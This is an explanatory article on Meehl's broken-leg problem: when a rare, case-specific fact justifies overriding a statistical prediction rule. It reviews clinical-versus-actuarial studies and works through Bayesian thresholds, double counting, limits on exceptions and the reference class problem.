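# Broken-leg cases: when case-specific knowledge should override a statistical rule

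## Statistical rules, expert judgment and the problem of exceptions

In a broken-leg case, someone knows a rare fact about a person or event that makes a usually reliable statistical forecast plainly wrong. The name comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who imagined a formula that gives a professor a high chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night, and an observer who knows that the professor has a broken leg. Nobody would trust the formula in that case. Yet parole boards, admissions committees and clinicians, who see special circumstances in many of their cases, have seldom forecast better than a formula and have often forecast worse. The subject developed in clinical psychology in the middle of the twentieth century, but the same difficulty arises wherever people forecast from past cases, including when they extend a trend in artificial intelligence.

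### Two ways of combining facts

A statistical rule is a fixed procedure, such as a formula, table or computer program, that forecasts an outcome from recorded facts about a case, using relations found in past cases. Anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same answer. Many authors call such rules actuarial, after the tables that insurers use. Expert judgment is a forecast that a person makes by combining the facts mentally, alone or in a meeting. The older literature calls this clinical judgment, even when the expert is a dean or a parole board member.

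Statistical rules and expert judgment differ in how they combine facts, and either can use facts of any kind. A psychologist who looks over a set of test scores and forms an impression is using expert judgment, even though the scores are numerical. An interviewer's impression can go into a formula once it is recorded as a rating. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe a 1941 scale for forecasting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 items from social histories and psychiatric examinations, some as interpretive as whether a patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. It correctly forecast the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff, forecasting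 in conference, were correct for 52% and 49%.

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. Burgess took 21 facts from each file, such as the crime, the sentence, the prisoner's age and the number of previous offences. He counted how many of them experts considered favourable, giving each fact equal weight. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports the two ends of the resulting table. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. To use the table on a new applicant, a clerk counts the favourable factors, finds the row and reads off how often past parolees in that row failed.

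Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly more accurate than the count in forecasting success and much less accurate in forecasting failure. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave a forecast for everyone. Such comparisons usually rely on the hit rate, the share of forecasts that turn out right. Burgess's study shows that a single hit rate can hide the difference between a forecaster's accuracy on successes and on failures, and that it is misleadingly high for a forecaster who is allowed to skip the hard cases.

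### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl set out the general question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He limited it to problems with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will pass. Recht notes that Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. For problems with a short list of answers, a fair comparison between experts and statistical rules has to meet two conditions.

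A fair comparison requires the expert and the rule to work from the same data. Suppose a psychiatrist has interviewed a prisoner and the rule uses only the prisoner's file. If the psychiatrist forecasts better, the interview may be the whole reason, so the result is not evidence that the psychiatrist combines facts better than the rule does. Unequal data is acceptable when the expert has everything the rule uses plus additional information and still does no better, because a lack of information cannot explain that result.

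The other condition is that researchers test the rule on fresh cases. Anyone who chooses a formula's weights to fit one sample also fits the chance features of that sample. With only 25 men and a thick file on each, an analyst could find some combination of facts, perhaps including month of birth, that picks out all 19 who failed but would be useless for the next 25. Testing a rule on cases that played no part in building it is called cross-validation, and the loss of accuracy that usually appears is called shrinkage. An expert's forecasts don't need this test if the expert makes them before the outcome is known, so the comparison would favour the rule if researchers skipped it. Shrinkage was a small risk for Burgess, because he had a large sample, fixed his list of factors in advance and did not try to find the best weights.

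Cross-validation in this sense draws the new cases from the same population as the old ones. Grove and Meehl treat applying a rule to a different population, such as another clinic's patients, as a separate problem. They expect the rule to lose some accuracy there too, but seldom enough to eliminate a large advantage over the local experts, whose experience also comes from a particular population.

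### What the comparisons found

Meehl's book covered about 20 studies, and none showed the experts outperforming the rules once a statistical error in one study was corrected. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The forecasts concerned health and human behaviour, including diagnoses, the results of treatment, success in training, parole violations and even the bankruptcy of firms. The human judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to highly specialised doctors. Grove and Meehl admitted any mechanical procedure that gives exactly reproducible results, so some of the "rules" were very crude, such as one cut-off on one measurement.

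They took the median difference in accuracy within each study and converted it to a common scale. They counted a study for one side only if the difference reached a threshold that they call somewhat arbitrary, equivalent to a hit rate of 60% against 50%. For studies that reported correlations (where 1 means forecasts match outcomes perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated), the threshold corresponds to about 0.57 against 0.50. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the expert.

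In every study the experts had at least as much information as the rule used, and in most they had more. The difference was large in Sarbin's 1943 study, where an equation predicted the grades of first-year college students from two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, an interviewer's notes, personality and interest inventories, further tests and an eight-page form filled in by the student, and they then interviewed the student themselves. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did and men's grades less well.

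Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which experts do better than statistical rules. The eight studies in which experts did better had no field or profession in common, and they attributed these results to a combination of chance and the experts' extra information. That is plausible, but eight scattered studies could not reveal a small area in which experts have a real advantage. Experience and professional training made little difference to the result.

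The 64 ties can be interpreted in more than one way. Grove and Meehl count them in the rule's favor because a rule is cheaper to apply. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. On accuracy alone, the rule was clearly better in just under half the studies and clearly worse in 6%.

Later reviews mostly agree. In a 2006 meta-analysis summarised by Recht, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured the clinician. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. Forecasts of job performance correlated with the outcome at 0.44 on average when a formula combined the facts and at 0.28 when experts did. The formula's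 advantage was smaller for other outcomes, and for two of them it disappeared, but did not reverse, under the strictest correction for shrinkage. Kuncel and colleagues suggest a likely cause, which is that experts give the same fact more weight for one candidate than for another, and this inconsistency usually makes their forecasts worse. A formula that copies an expert's own average weights tends to forecast better than that expert.

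For a long time, the evidence comparing risk assessment tools with unaided judgment in forecasting crime was weaker than its reputation. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined the 46 studies of unaided judgment behind earlier reviews. Two-thirds dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had a high risk of bias. Many recorded no forecasts and instead used decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) ran a new meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared the two methods directly, covering 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores on the tools forecast violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgment did, and the advantage remained after accounting for risk of bias.

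The main qualification comes from medical diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 46 comparisons between doctors and rules for conditions such as blood clots in the lung, broken ankles and appendicitis. They separated two kinds of error that a hit rate combines: declaring a sick patient healthy, and sending a healthy patient for needless tests or treatment. In 36 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those the rule also cleared more patients. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons, and in two it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much suspicion each side required before calling a patient ill.

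In 33 of these comparisons, the doctors had collected their facts in a structured way, often including facts the rule used, which may have made their judgment more orderly than usual. But many of the studies had a weakness that would tend to favor the rule, because researchers often calculated its result afterwards and may have known the true diagnosis. A rule seems to have little or no advantage when a doctor can examine the patient and is diagnosing a current problem. The advantage that Grove and Meehl reported has held up for forecasts of what people will do later.

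### When to use one's head

All these results are averages. Recht argues that scoring by averages nearly settles the contest in advance, and Burgess's table shows why. Of the 25 men with the fewest favourable factors, 19 failed. A forecaster who predicts failure for all 25 is right 19 times, or 76%. A forecaster who knows only that the men belong to this group and tries to guess which six will succeed is right about 16 times on average, or 64%. As long as future cases resemble past ones, nobody limited to the recorded facts can improve on the best single forecast for each group. To do better, an expert needs a fact that the rule lacks and must interpret it correctly.

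Such facts exist. The rule was wrong about six of those 25 men, and someone who knew them well might have seen why. Exceptional facts can matter even if each is rare because, as Grove and Meehl point out, many different ones may together affect a sizeable group of cases.

Practitioners often reply that they use both methods. This is sensible in research, where clinical experience can suggest facts to add to a formula and an expert's rating can be one of its inputs. But a committee deciding on an applicant has to act even when the methods disagree. If the equation forecasts that the applicant will do well in dental school and the committee, having read the same file, forecasts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject. Averaging the two forecasts doesn't resolve this, because a fixed average is a new rule with the committee's opinion as one of its inputs, and the committee must still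 decide whether it may depart from the result. Experts who are shown the rule's output before they decide face the same choice.

In 1957 Meehl put the practical question in the title of a paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* Experts who always override the rule give up the accuracy that rules have shown in study after study, but experts who never override it will predict that a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema. When a rule and an expert disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right, so a useful answer to Meehl's question has to identify, before the outcome is known, the disagreements in which the expert is more likely to be right.

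## What makes a fact a broken leg

In Meehl's 1957 paper, a sociologist's formula gives Professor X a 0.90 probability of going to the cinema, and a doctor reports the broken leg. In Grove and Meehl's 1996 version, the probability is 0.84 and the professor is in a hip cast with a fractured thigh bone. The hip cast fixes a weakness in the original story, since many people with a broken ankle can get to a cinema on crutches.

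A broken leg is a rare fact about one case that the rule does not include and that reliably reverses the rule's forecast for that case. This definition raises two problems. A carefully built rule should already include the facts that matter most, and if the records contain no earlier case of a fact, it is not obvious how anyone can know that it reverses the forecast.

### Why the formula lacks the fact, and why one can still rely on it

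Meehl's sociologist had fitted the equation to 500 people and checked it on 250 more, and none of the 750 had a broken leg. Even a careful sociologist could draw such a sample. If one person in 1,000 has a leg in plaster on a given Friday, a sample of 750 has a 47% chance of including no one who does. One or two such people would be too few to give the fact a weight in the equation, and the sociologist would need a sample of 20,000 to expect 20 of them. Many other rare facts, such as an arrest that afternoon, would keep a person from the cinema just as surely, and each would need its own 20 cases. Combinations of facts make the problem worse. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, which is why insurers do not attempt a life table for every combination.

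The sociologist can still rely on the doctor's report because a broken leg belongs to the wider class of immobilising injuries, and nearly everyone has known people with such injuries and seen what they stopped doing. Meehl tested this explanation by imagining a strange culture in which people in casts had been seen at the cinema. An observer there would have much less reason to drop the equation's forecast, even though the professor's injury would be the same. Confidence in the exception therefore comes from past cases, as confidence in the equation does, but the cases behind the exception are far more numerous and nobody has written them down.

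A reference class is the group of past cases whose frequency serves as the probability for a new case. Every case belongs to many reference classes. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with the chance that Meehl would die within the year. The figure for white men aged 75 rises when they add his damaged heart valve, falls when they add that he walks five miles a day and has quit smoking, and rises again when they add his thickened heart muscle. Each figure is correct for its group. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised choosing the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl find this advice incomplete because stability is a matter of degree.

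For Professor X, the narrowest group would be people with the same age, occupation and habits and a newly broken leg, but that group is empty. The sociologist has to widen it by ignoring either the broken leg or the other characteristics. He should ignore the other characteristics, because age and occupation make hardly any difference to whether someone in a hip cast goes out for the evening.

### Four features of the example

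Meehl listed four features that separate the broken leg from the reasons clinicians usually give for departing from a formula. He contrasted it with the case of a veteran called Jones, where a clinician wants to overrule the formula's forecast because Jones supposedly has a psychological problem concerning his mother.

The broken leg is an objective fact. Anyone can check it by visiting the professor or looking at the X-ray, and two people who do so will agree about what they see. The clinician has to infer Jones's problem from what he says or from his answers to a test, and a colleague with the same notes may infer something else. If two clinicians disagree about three in ten such patients, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, and they still have to predict what the problem would lead the patient to do.

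A broken leg also has a near-perfect link to the outcome, because people in hip casts almost never spend the evening at a cinema. Grove and Meehl stress that this knowledge comes from universal experience of immobility, not from studies of cinema-going. Jones's problem may be real, but many people with difficult feelings about their mothers still behave as a formula would predict, and the clinician doesn't know how many. How strong the link must be depends partly on the probability the formula gives for Jones.

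A broken leg does not interact with the other variables, meaning that its effect does not depend on them. A hip cast keeps film lovers at home as surely as people who dislike films. This matters because most of the injured people anyone has known were not keen cinema-goers, whereas Professor X, with a probability of 0.90, presumably is. If sufficiently keen people went out despite the injury, general experience would mislead the observer in this case. The effect of a problem with one's mother, by contrast, could easily vary with age, marriage or previous illness, and the formula may already use some of these facts. The clinician would therefore have to know how people with the problem who otherwise resemble Jones behave, not just how people with the problem usually behave.

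Finally, predicting from a broken leg requires no doubtful theory. The prediction that someone in a cast will miss the cinema rests only on the assumption that people who cannot walk tend to stay where they are. To predict Jones's later conduct from his feelings about his mother, the clinician needs a theory of how those feelings shape adult behaviour, and psychologists have always disputed such theories. Meehl knew the dispute at first hand. Recht recounts that Freud's school drew Meehl to psychology and that he then trained under a firmly anti-Freudian faculty in Minnesota.

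The clinician could still be right about Jones, but the cinema example is no reason to be confident, because Jones's case shares none of the features that justify confidence in that example.

In 1996 Grove and Meehl reduced the list to two requirements, near certainty about the fact and near certainty about its correlation with the outcome. The shorter list loses little logically, since interactions and doubtful theories are both reasons to distrust the correlation, but the longer one is more useful for deciding a case. A parole officer can rarely measure how closely a special circumstance is linked to reoffending, but can ask whether its effect would depend on the prisoner's age and whether colleagues from another school of thought would accept the reasoning.

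### When theory can stand in for past cases

The requirement about theory excludes only doubtful theories. Meehl's example of a sound theory was the physics behind the atomic bomb. Before 1945 nobody had seen such a bomb explode, so there was no record of how often one would, but physicists had good grounds for expecting an explosion because their theory had passed many other tests. They trusted some calculations more than others. The Manhattan Project tested its complicated plutonium design in New Mexico in July 1945, but the United States dropped the simpler uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test.

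In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave three conditions under which forecasts from theory succeed. The forecaster must have access to the major causes of the outcome, accurate instruments for measuring them, and a well-corroborated theory that leads from the measurements to a specific result. The bomb's designers came close to meeting all three. They knew what drove a chain reaction, could measure the relevant properties of their materials, and could calculate the expected result.

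Every condition is hard to meet in a forecast about Jones, and the one about causes may be the hardest. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that some important influences on behaviour do not occur until after the forecast. Whether a parolee stays out of trouble may depend on which old friends he happens to meet in his first few days out of jail. Even a perfect theory of criminal conduct would not help a parole board that cannot know about that meeting.

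Facts about minds can occasionally support near-certain predictions. Grove and Meehl give the example of someone who has scored 75 on repeated intelligence tests and who also counts as intellectually disabled by other social criteria. One can confidently predict that this person will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics. Grove and Meehl fairly call such situations bizarre, since an admissions committee would not need help deciding on that applicant. In the cases that committees actually discuss, someone who argues from a mechanism has to show that the three conditions hold. The same is true of someone who makes a claim about what a new AI training method will do.

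### Five things that are not broken legs

Some rules contain a stop item, a fact that settles the forecast regardless of the other facts. Suppose the sociologist's instructions tell the clerk to forecast "no" for anyone in hospital. A clerk who does so for a hospital patient has followed the rule rather than overridden it. If the forecast is right, it is evidence for the rule and doesn't count as a successful override. Once someone has recognised a broken leg, they can add it to the instructions as a stop item so that the next clerk needs no discretion.

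Giving a new weight to a fact that the rule already uses does not make that fact a broken leg. An admissions officer might say that poor grades should count for less with this applicant. The grades are already in the formula, so the officer has only changed their weight for one person. Dawes and his co-authors describe a 1972 study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a form of cancer, that shows how badly experts can weigh facts. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine characteristics and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. Scores from a formula that combined the pathologists' own ratings of the characteristics had a modest but real relation to survival. Grove and Meehl suspect that perhaps most disagreements between clinicians and formulas come from such reweighting, or from clinicians applying their own weights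 inconsistently, with no special fact involved.

If the officer explains that the applicant was seriously ill during the final year, that is a new fact, but it may not be a broken leg, because illness during a degree is fairly common and a rule could take account of it. Common variables that a rule omits often matter a great deal. In a study of Pennsylvania parolees that Dawes and colleagues report, interviewers rated each prisoner's potential for assault. Among parolees who were convicted again, these ratings correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of the new crime, while a yes-or-no judgment about past heroin use correlated at 0.45. An officer whose parole table omits heroin use has good reason to distrust it, but the omission affects every prisoner who has used the drug, so the remedy is to add the variable and test the new table.

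Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, recommend overriding a rule only in very unusual circumstances, but their example is an omitted variable. Researchers sometimes discover that adding variables improves a rule, and experts who take that evidence into account might well do better than the unimproved rule. Such an advantage can be temporary. Dawes and colleagues cite an intensive-care doctor who, after examining the patients, forecast better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiology and chronic health. A later version, APACHE-III, forecast survival to hospital discharge better than doctors did.

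Business forecasters use the term even more broadly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists a supply shortage, a recent change of trend and a planned promotion as possible "broken-leg" cues. A shop that runs a promotion every month has data on dozens of them, so a sales model that leaves promotions out is missing a common variable. A shortage caused by a fire at the only factory is much closer to Meehl's example.

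People easily mistake a common fact for a rare one when they look only at the case in hand. Dawes found this out on the committee that admitted psychology graduate students at Oregon. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants whose grades and test scores were above a cut-off, but he secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a strength that the numbers did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength, so the strengths, though real, gave no reason to prefer the applicants with lower scores.

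A change in the stakes can also look like an exception to the rule. Suppose a rule gives a patient a 3% chance of a blood clot in the lung, and the doctor would normally send such a patient home. This patient lives alone, a day's journey from the nearest hospital, so the doctor orders a scan. The distance makes a missed clot more dangerous, which can justify a different decision even though the chance of a clot is still 3%. If the scan is clear, it would be wrong to score the decision as a mistaken disagreement with the rule, because the doctor never disputed the forecast.

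The last source of confusion is a hunch that cannot be traced to a specific fact. An experienced interviewer may feel that a prisoner is not ready for release and be unable to say why. The feeling might be a response to something real. Meehl accepted that a clinician's brain could notice unusual patterns that the statistical methods of his day missed. In a passage Recht quotes, he took such patterns seriously only if the clinician arrived at "a formulable sort of guess", which others could then check against outcomes. A bare hunch does not qualify as a broken leg, because nobody else can inspect it, look for its link to the outcome or ask whether it depends on facts the rule already contains. The interviewer can still rate every prisoner by feeling, and the ratings belong in the rule if they turn out to predict anything.

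### Three hard examples

Suppose the observer learns that Professor X has already bought a ticket for Friday's film. A ticket is as objective as a cast and is strongly linked to attendance, but it supports the equation's forecast that the professor will go. It might raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.97. For someone to whom the equation gives 0.10, a ticket could reverse the forecast. A broken leg would not, because that person was already expected to stay at home. Whether a fact is a broken leg therefore depends on the rule and the forecast it makes for the particular case.

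Even for the person at 0.10, the ticket falls short of Meehl's example in two ways. People sometimes miss films they have paid for because they are tired or their plans change, and nothing physically forces a ticket-holder to go. Buying a ticket in advance is also common, so the sociologist could have asked all 750 people about it and included their answers in the equation.

Now suppose that Professor X does not have a broken leg but has used a wheelchair for years. This does not show that the 0.90 is wrong, because long-term wheelchair users do go to the cinema, like the people with the supposed obstacle in Meehl's imaginary culture. Someone who reasoned that the professor cannot walk and is therefore immobile would be relying on too broad a class. "People who cannot walk" includes both patients in hip casts and long-term wheelchair users, two groups that go to the cinema at very different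 rates.

The kind of data behind the equation also matters. In Recht's telling, 90% is the share of Fridays on which Professor Glotz goes to the cinema. If Glotz used a wheelchair on all those Fridays, the figure already reflects it, and lowering the forecast would count the wheelchair twice. An equation based only on other people's age and occupation would not include the wheelchair. Adjusting the forecast might then be reasonable, but the size of the adjustment would depend on whether the local cinema has step-free access and how the professor usually travels. The broken leg does not interact with other facts in this way. Timing explains much of the difference, because the leg broke after the habits behind the forecast had formed, while the wheelchair was part of those habits.

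A bad cold is harder to classify, because it does make the outing less likely. It is also reasonably objective, at least when there is a fever to measure, but colds are common. If 4% of people have one on any given Friday, about 30 of the sociologist's 750 people had one, and the equation's probabilities already average over them. The effect also varies, since a film lover may go out with a cold that would keep a less enthusiastic person in bed. If half of the people who resemble Professor X go to the cinema despite a bad cold, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50, a large change that leaves the observer with no reason to forecast either answer.

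Illness varies by degrees, from a cold to pneumonia that puts someone in the hospital, and at some level of severity it reverses the forecast. That level depends on the original forecast as well as the illness, because it takes stronger evidence to overturn a probability of 0.90 than one of 0.60.

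## How strong a fact must be to reverse a rule's forecast

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence arrives, so it can be used to calculate exactly how strong a fact must be to overturn a forecast. It comes from a posthumous 1764 essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, and 0.90 is 9 to 1.

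### The threshold

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a fact is as evidence. It is how much more probable the fact is if the outcome will occur than if it will not. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after learning the fact = odds before × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American death records. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so a random American had a 0.9% chance of dying. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, which gives old age a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises the chance of death to 8.2%. Old age is strong evidence, but survival is still the best forecast for someone aged 75 or over, because the odds against dying started at more than 100 to 1.

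A yes-or-no forecast reverses when the odds cross 1 to 1. The odds that Professor X goes to the cinema start at 9 to 1, so a new fact reverses the forecast only if its likelihood ratio is below 1/9, meaning the fact is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. In general, a forecast with probability p reverses when the ratio is below (1 − p)/p, which is 1/3 for a forecast of 0.75.

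| Rule's forecast | Odds | Forecast reverses if the likelihood ratio is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 1/9 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1/99 |

Counting people gives the same result. The equation predicts that 900 of 1,000 people who resemble Professor X will be at the cinema and 100 will be at home. Suppose some fact is true of 10 of those at home. For people with that fact, "no" is a better forecast than "yes" only if the fact is true of fewer than 10 of the 900 cinema-goers. The bad cold that lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.50 has a ratio of 1/9, which is exactly the threshold at which the two forecasts are equally good.

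A hip cast is much stronger evidence than is needed to reverse the forecast. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 people like Professor X are in hip casts on a given Friday, and that one of those 100 goes to the cinema. The likelihood ratio is then about 1/890, and the professor's chance of going falls to 0.01. The observer does not need to know these figures accurately. Even if 20 of the 100 went, the ratio would be 1/36 and the forecast would still reverse.

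This tolerance matters because people can rarely measa likelihood ratio for a rare fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, people may be able to set reasonable upper and lower limits on a ratio even when the individual probabilities are vague. For the hip cast, any believable upper limit is well below 1/9. A clinician who wants to overturn a forecast of 0.75 but can only place the ratio between 1/5 and 1/2 has a weaker case, because those limits give probabilities of 0.38 and 0.60.

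### When the fact may be wrong

So far the observer has been certain of the fact. The clinician who wants to overrule the formula for Jones has only inferred that Jones has a problem concerning his mother, and may be wrong. The forecast should then be an average of two probabilities, one if the inference is right and one if it is wrong, each weighted by how likely that case is.

Some invented figures show the effect. The formula gives Jones a 0.75 chance of doing well. If he really has the problem, his chance is 0.45. Clinicians who see this sign read it correctly 60% of the time, and a misread sign carries no information, so in that case his chance remains 0.75. The result is:

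0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.57

The clinician has found something that would reverse the formula's forecast if it were certainly true, but it is doubtful enough that the forecast stands. With these figures, Jones's chance would fall below one half only if the clinician read the sign correctly more than five times in six.

The same sum for Professor X gives a very different answer. Suppose the doctor's report of a hip cast is right 99% of the time, and that a professor in a cast has a 0.01 chance of going:

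0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.02

Even a rumour about the cast with a 50% chance of being true would lower the probability to 0.46, just enough to reverse the forecast. A report needs only about a 45% chance of being true to reverse it, because the fact makes such a large difference when it is true.

Grove and Meehl ask for near certainty about both the fact and its effect. Mathematically, a doubtful fact can still reverse the forecast if its effect is very large, but if the effect is small, even certainty about the fact is not enough. For example, if Jones's problem lowered his chance only to 0.55, the forecast would stay the same even if we were sure he had the problem. Grove and Meehl's stricter standard is still a sensible safety margin, because the person who estimates the fact's certainty and effect is usually the person who wants to override the rule.

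An inference also becomes less certain with each uncertain step. Suppose a clinician infers from a remark that Jones resents his mother, and then infers from the resentment that he will resist treatment. If each step is right 80% of the time and errors in the two steps are independent, both are right only 64% of the time.

The assumption that a misread sign carries no information can also be wrong. Perhaps clinicians tend to see the problem in patients who say little, and quiet patients do worse in treatment whatever they feel about their mothers. Jones's chance would then be below 0.75 even if the clinician had misread him. The useful fact would be that he says little, which anyone can observe and the formula could include.

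### Evidence the rule has already used

The likelihood ratio must describe the fact's strength among people who are alike on all the rule's inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes every likelihood with a term for background information. If an expert leaves the rule's inputs out of that background, the same evidence can count twice.

Suppose an admissions formula uses school grades and gives an applicant a 0.75 chance of passing the course. The committee then reads a lukewarm letter from a teacher. Among all applicants, such letters are four times as common for those who go on to fail, so the ratio is 1/4 and the applicant's chance seems to fall to 0.43. But teachers write lukewarm letters mainly about students with poor grades, which the formula already takes into account. Among applicants with the same grades, the letters are only twice as common for those who fail. The correct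 ratio is 1/2, which makes the chance 0.60, so the formula's forecast that the applicant will pass does not change. These figures are invented, but the error is real, and radiologists can also make it when they combine an algorithm's result with their own reading of the same scan.

The correction can also give a fact more weight. A lukewarm letter about a student with excellent grades may be much more alarming than the same letter about an average student, because the teacher must have had a reason other than the grades. An expert therefore cannot discount every new fact by a fixed amount, and has to judge what it means for people with the same inputs.

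A broken leg largely avoids this double counting. Age and occupation have little to do with whether someone is in a hip cast this Friday, so the equation's forecast doesn't already reflect the cast.

Two new facts can overlap in the same way. At a case conference, one person mentions that Jones missed an appointment, and another that a nurse thinks he lacks motivation. If each fact has a ratio of 1/2, multiplying them gives 1/4, which is enough to reverse a forecast of 0.75. Multiplying is valid only if the facts are independent both among patients who do well and among patients who do badly. If the nurse formed her opinion because Jones missed the appointment, the two facts count as one with a ratio of 1/2, and his chance of doing well is 0.60.

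### How many exceptions a group can contain

If 75% of a group succeed, only 25 in every 100 fail, and this limits how many members can be exceptions to a forecast of success. For example, a subgroup with a 20% success rate can include at most 31 of every 100 members, because 80% of the subgroup fail and a larger one would need more failures than the whole group has.

To derive the general limit, let s be the subgroup's share of the group and q its success rate. The subgroup's failures make up s(1 − q) of the whole group, and this cannot exceed the 0.25 who fail, so

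s ≤ 0.25/(1 − q)

If a rule accurately forecasts a success rate of 0.75 for a group, a subgroup with a success rate of 0.45 can make up at most 45% of the group, and a subgroup in which nobody succeeds can make up at most 25%. Each limit is the group's failure rate divided by the subgroup's failure rate. When the forecast is 0.90, the group's failure rate is 0.10, so a subgroup with a success rate of 0.45 can make up at most 18%.

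Anyone can apply this limit to a committee's decisions without knowing the outcomes. Suppose a committee considers 100 applicants, each with a forecast 0.75 chance of success, and rejects 40 because it believes each has a special weakness that lowers the chance to 0.20. If it were right about all 40, about 32 of them would fail. But the forecast implies only about 25 failures among all 100 applicants, so the committee can be right about only some of those it rejected.

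A claim that comes near the limit is almost as implausible as one that exceeds it. If the committee had rejected 30 applicants on the same grounds, the claim would imply 24 failures among the 30 and only one among the remaining 70. The committee would have identified 24 of the 25 future failures, which would make it one of the best forecasters on record. The limit applies to all the facts combined, so it still holds when many different rare facts together affect a sizeable group of people, as Grove and Meehl rightly say they can.

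The limit holds only if the rule's figure is correct for the group as a whole. If the course has become harder and half of such applicants now fail, twice the share the formula predicts, the committee has discovered that the formula is out of date. The limit also holds only on average. In a batch of five applicants with forecasts of 0.75, all five will fail by chance about once in 1,000 such batches.

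### Which group supplies the probability

All these calculations start from the success rate of a reference class, but everyone belongs to many such classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. Life insurers face it daily. According to Grove and Meehl, a doctor examines the applicant and makes a recommendation, but if it contradicts a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the actuarial finding.

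Reichenbach's advice to take the narrowest group with a stable frequency leaves open how much precision to give up for a group that resembles the patient more closely. If the true success rate is 75%, a sample of 1,000 people will usually give a figure within 3 percentage points of it, a sample of 100 within 9 points, and a sample of 10 within about 27.

How precise a failure rate must be depends partly on what the forecaster needs to know. In Burgess's bottom group, 19 of only 25 parolees (76%) failed. The rate in a larger group of such men could easily have been 60% or 90%. The 76% figure is still good enough to forecast failure for a man in that group, because even 60% is more than half.

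Groups shrink quickly as more facts are used to define them. If Burgess had given every combination of his 21 factors its own row, his table would have needed more than two million rows for 3,000 men. He counted each man's favourable factors instead, which required at most 22 rows. This method assumes that two men with the same count have the same chance, even if one has a good work record and the other a short sentence. Any rule that adds up facts relies on a similar assumption, which allows it to give a forecast for a combination nobody has seen before.

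Sometimes there is no narrowest group to choose. In another of Grove and Meehl's examples, one study reports 80% success among depressed patients with a combination of three symptoms. A second study records only one of the symptoms but divides its patients by age or by the number of earlier episodes. Suppose the success rate in the second study is 50% for patients of Jones's age. Jones belongs to both groups, and neither group contains the other. Without a study of patients his age who have all three symptoms, we cannot use Reichenbach's advice to choose between the two figures.

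One response is to reject group frequencies. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, that person will either certainly reoffend or certainly not, and someone who knew all the causes could tell which. Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave a reply about medicine that applies equally well here. If every patient is too unique for counting to help, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is useless too.

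Grove and Meehl make a similar point with an example in which a mad dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette. One revolver has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. The prisoner should obviously choose the second revolver, even though he will pull the trigger only once and there is no series of trials to average over. He doesn't know which chamber will fire, and the proportion of live rounds is the best information he has.

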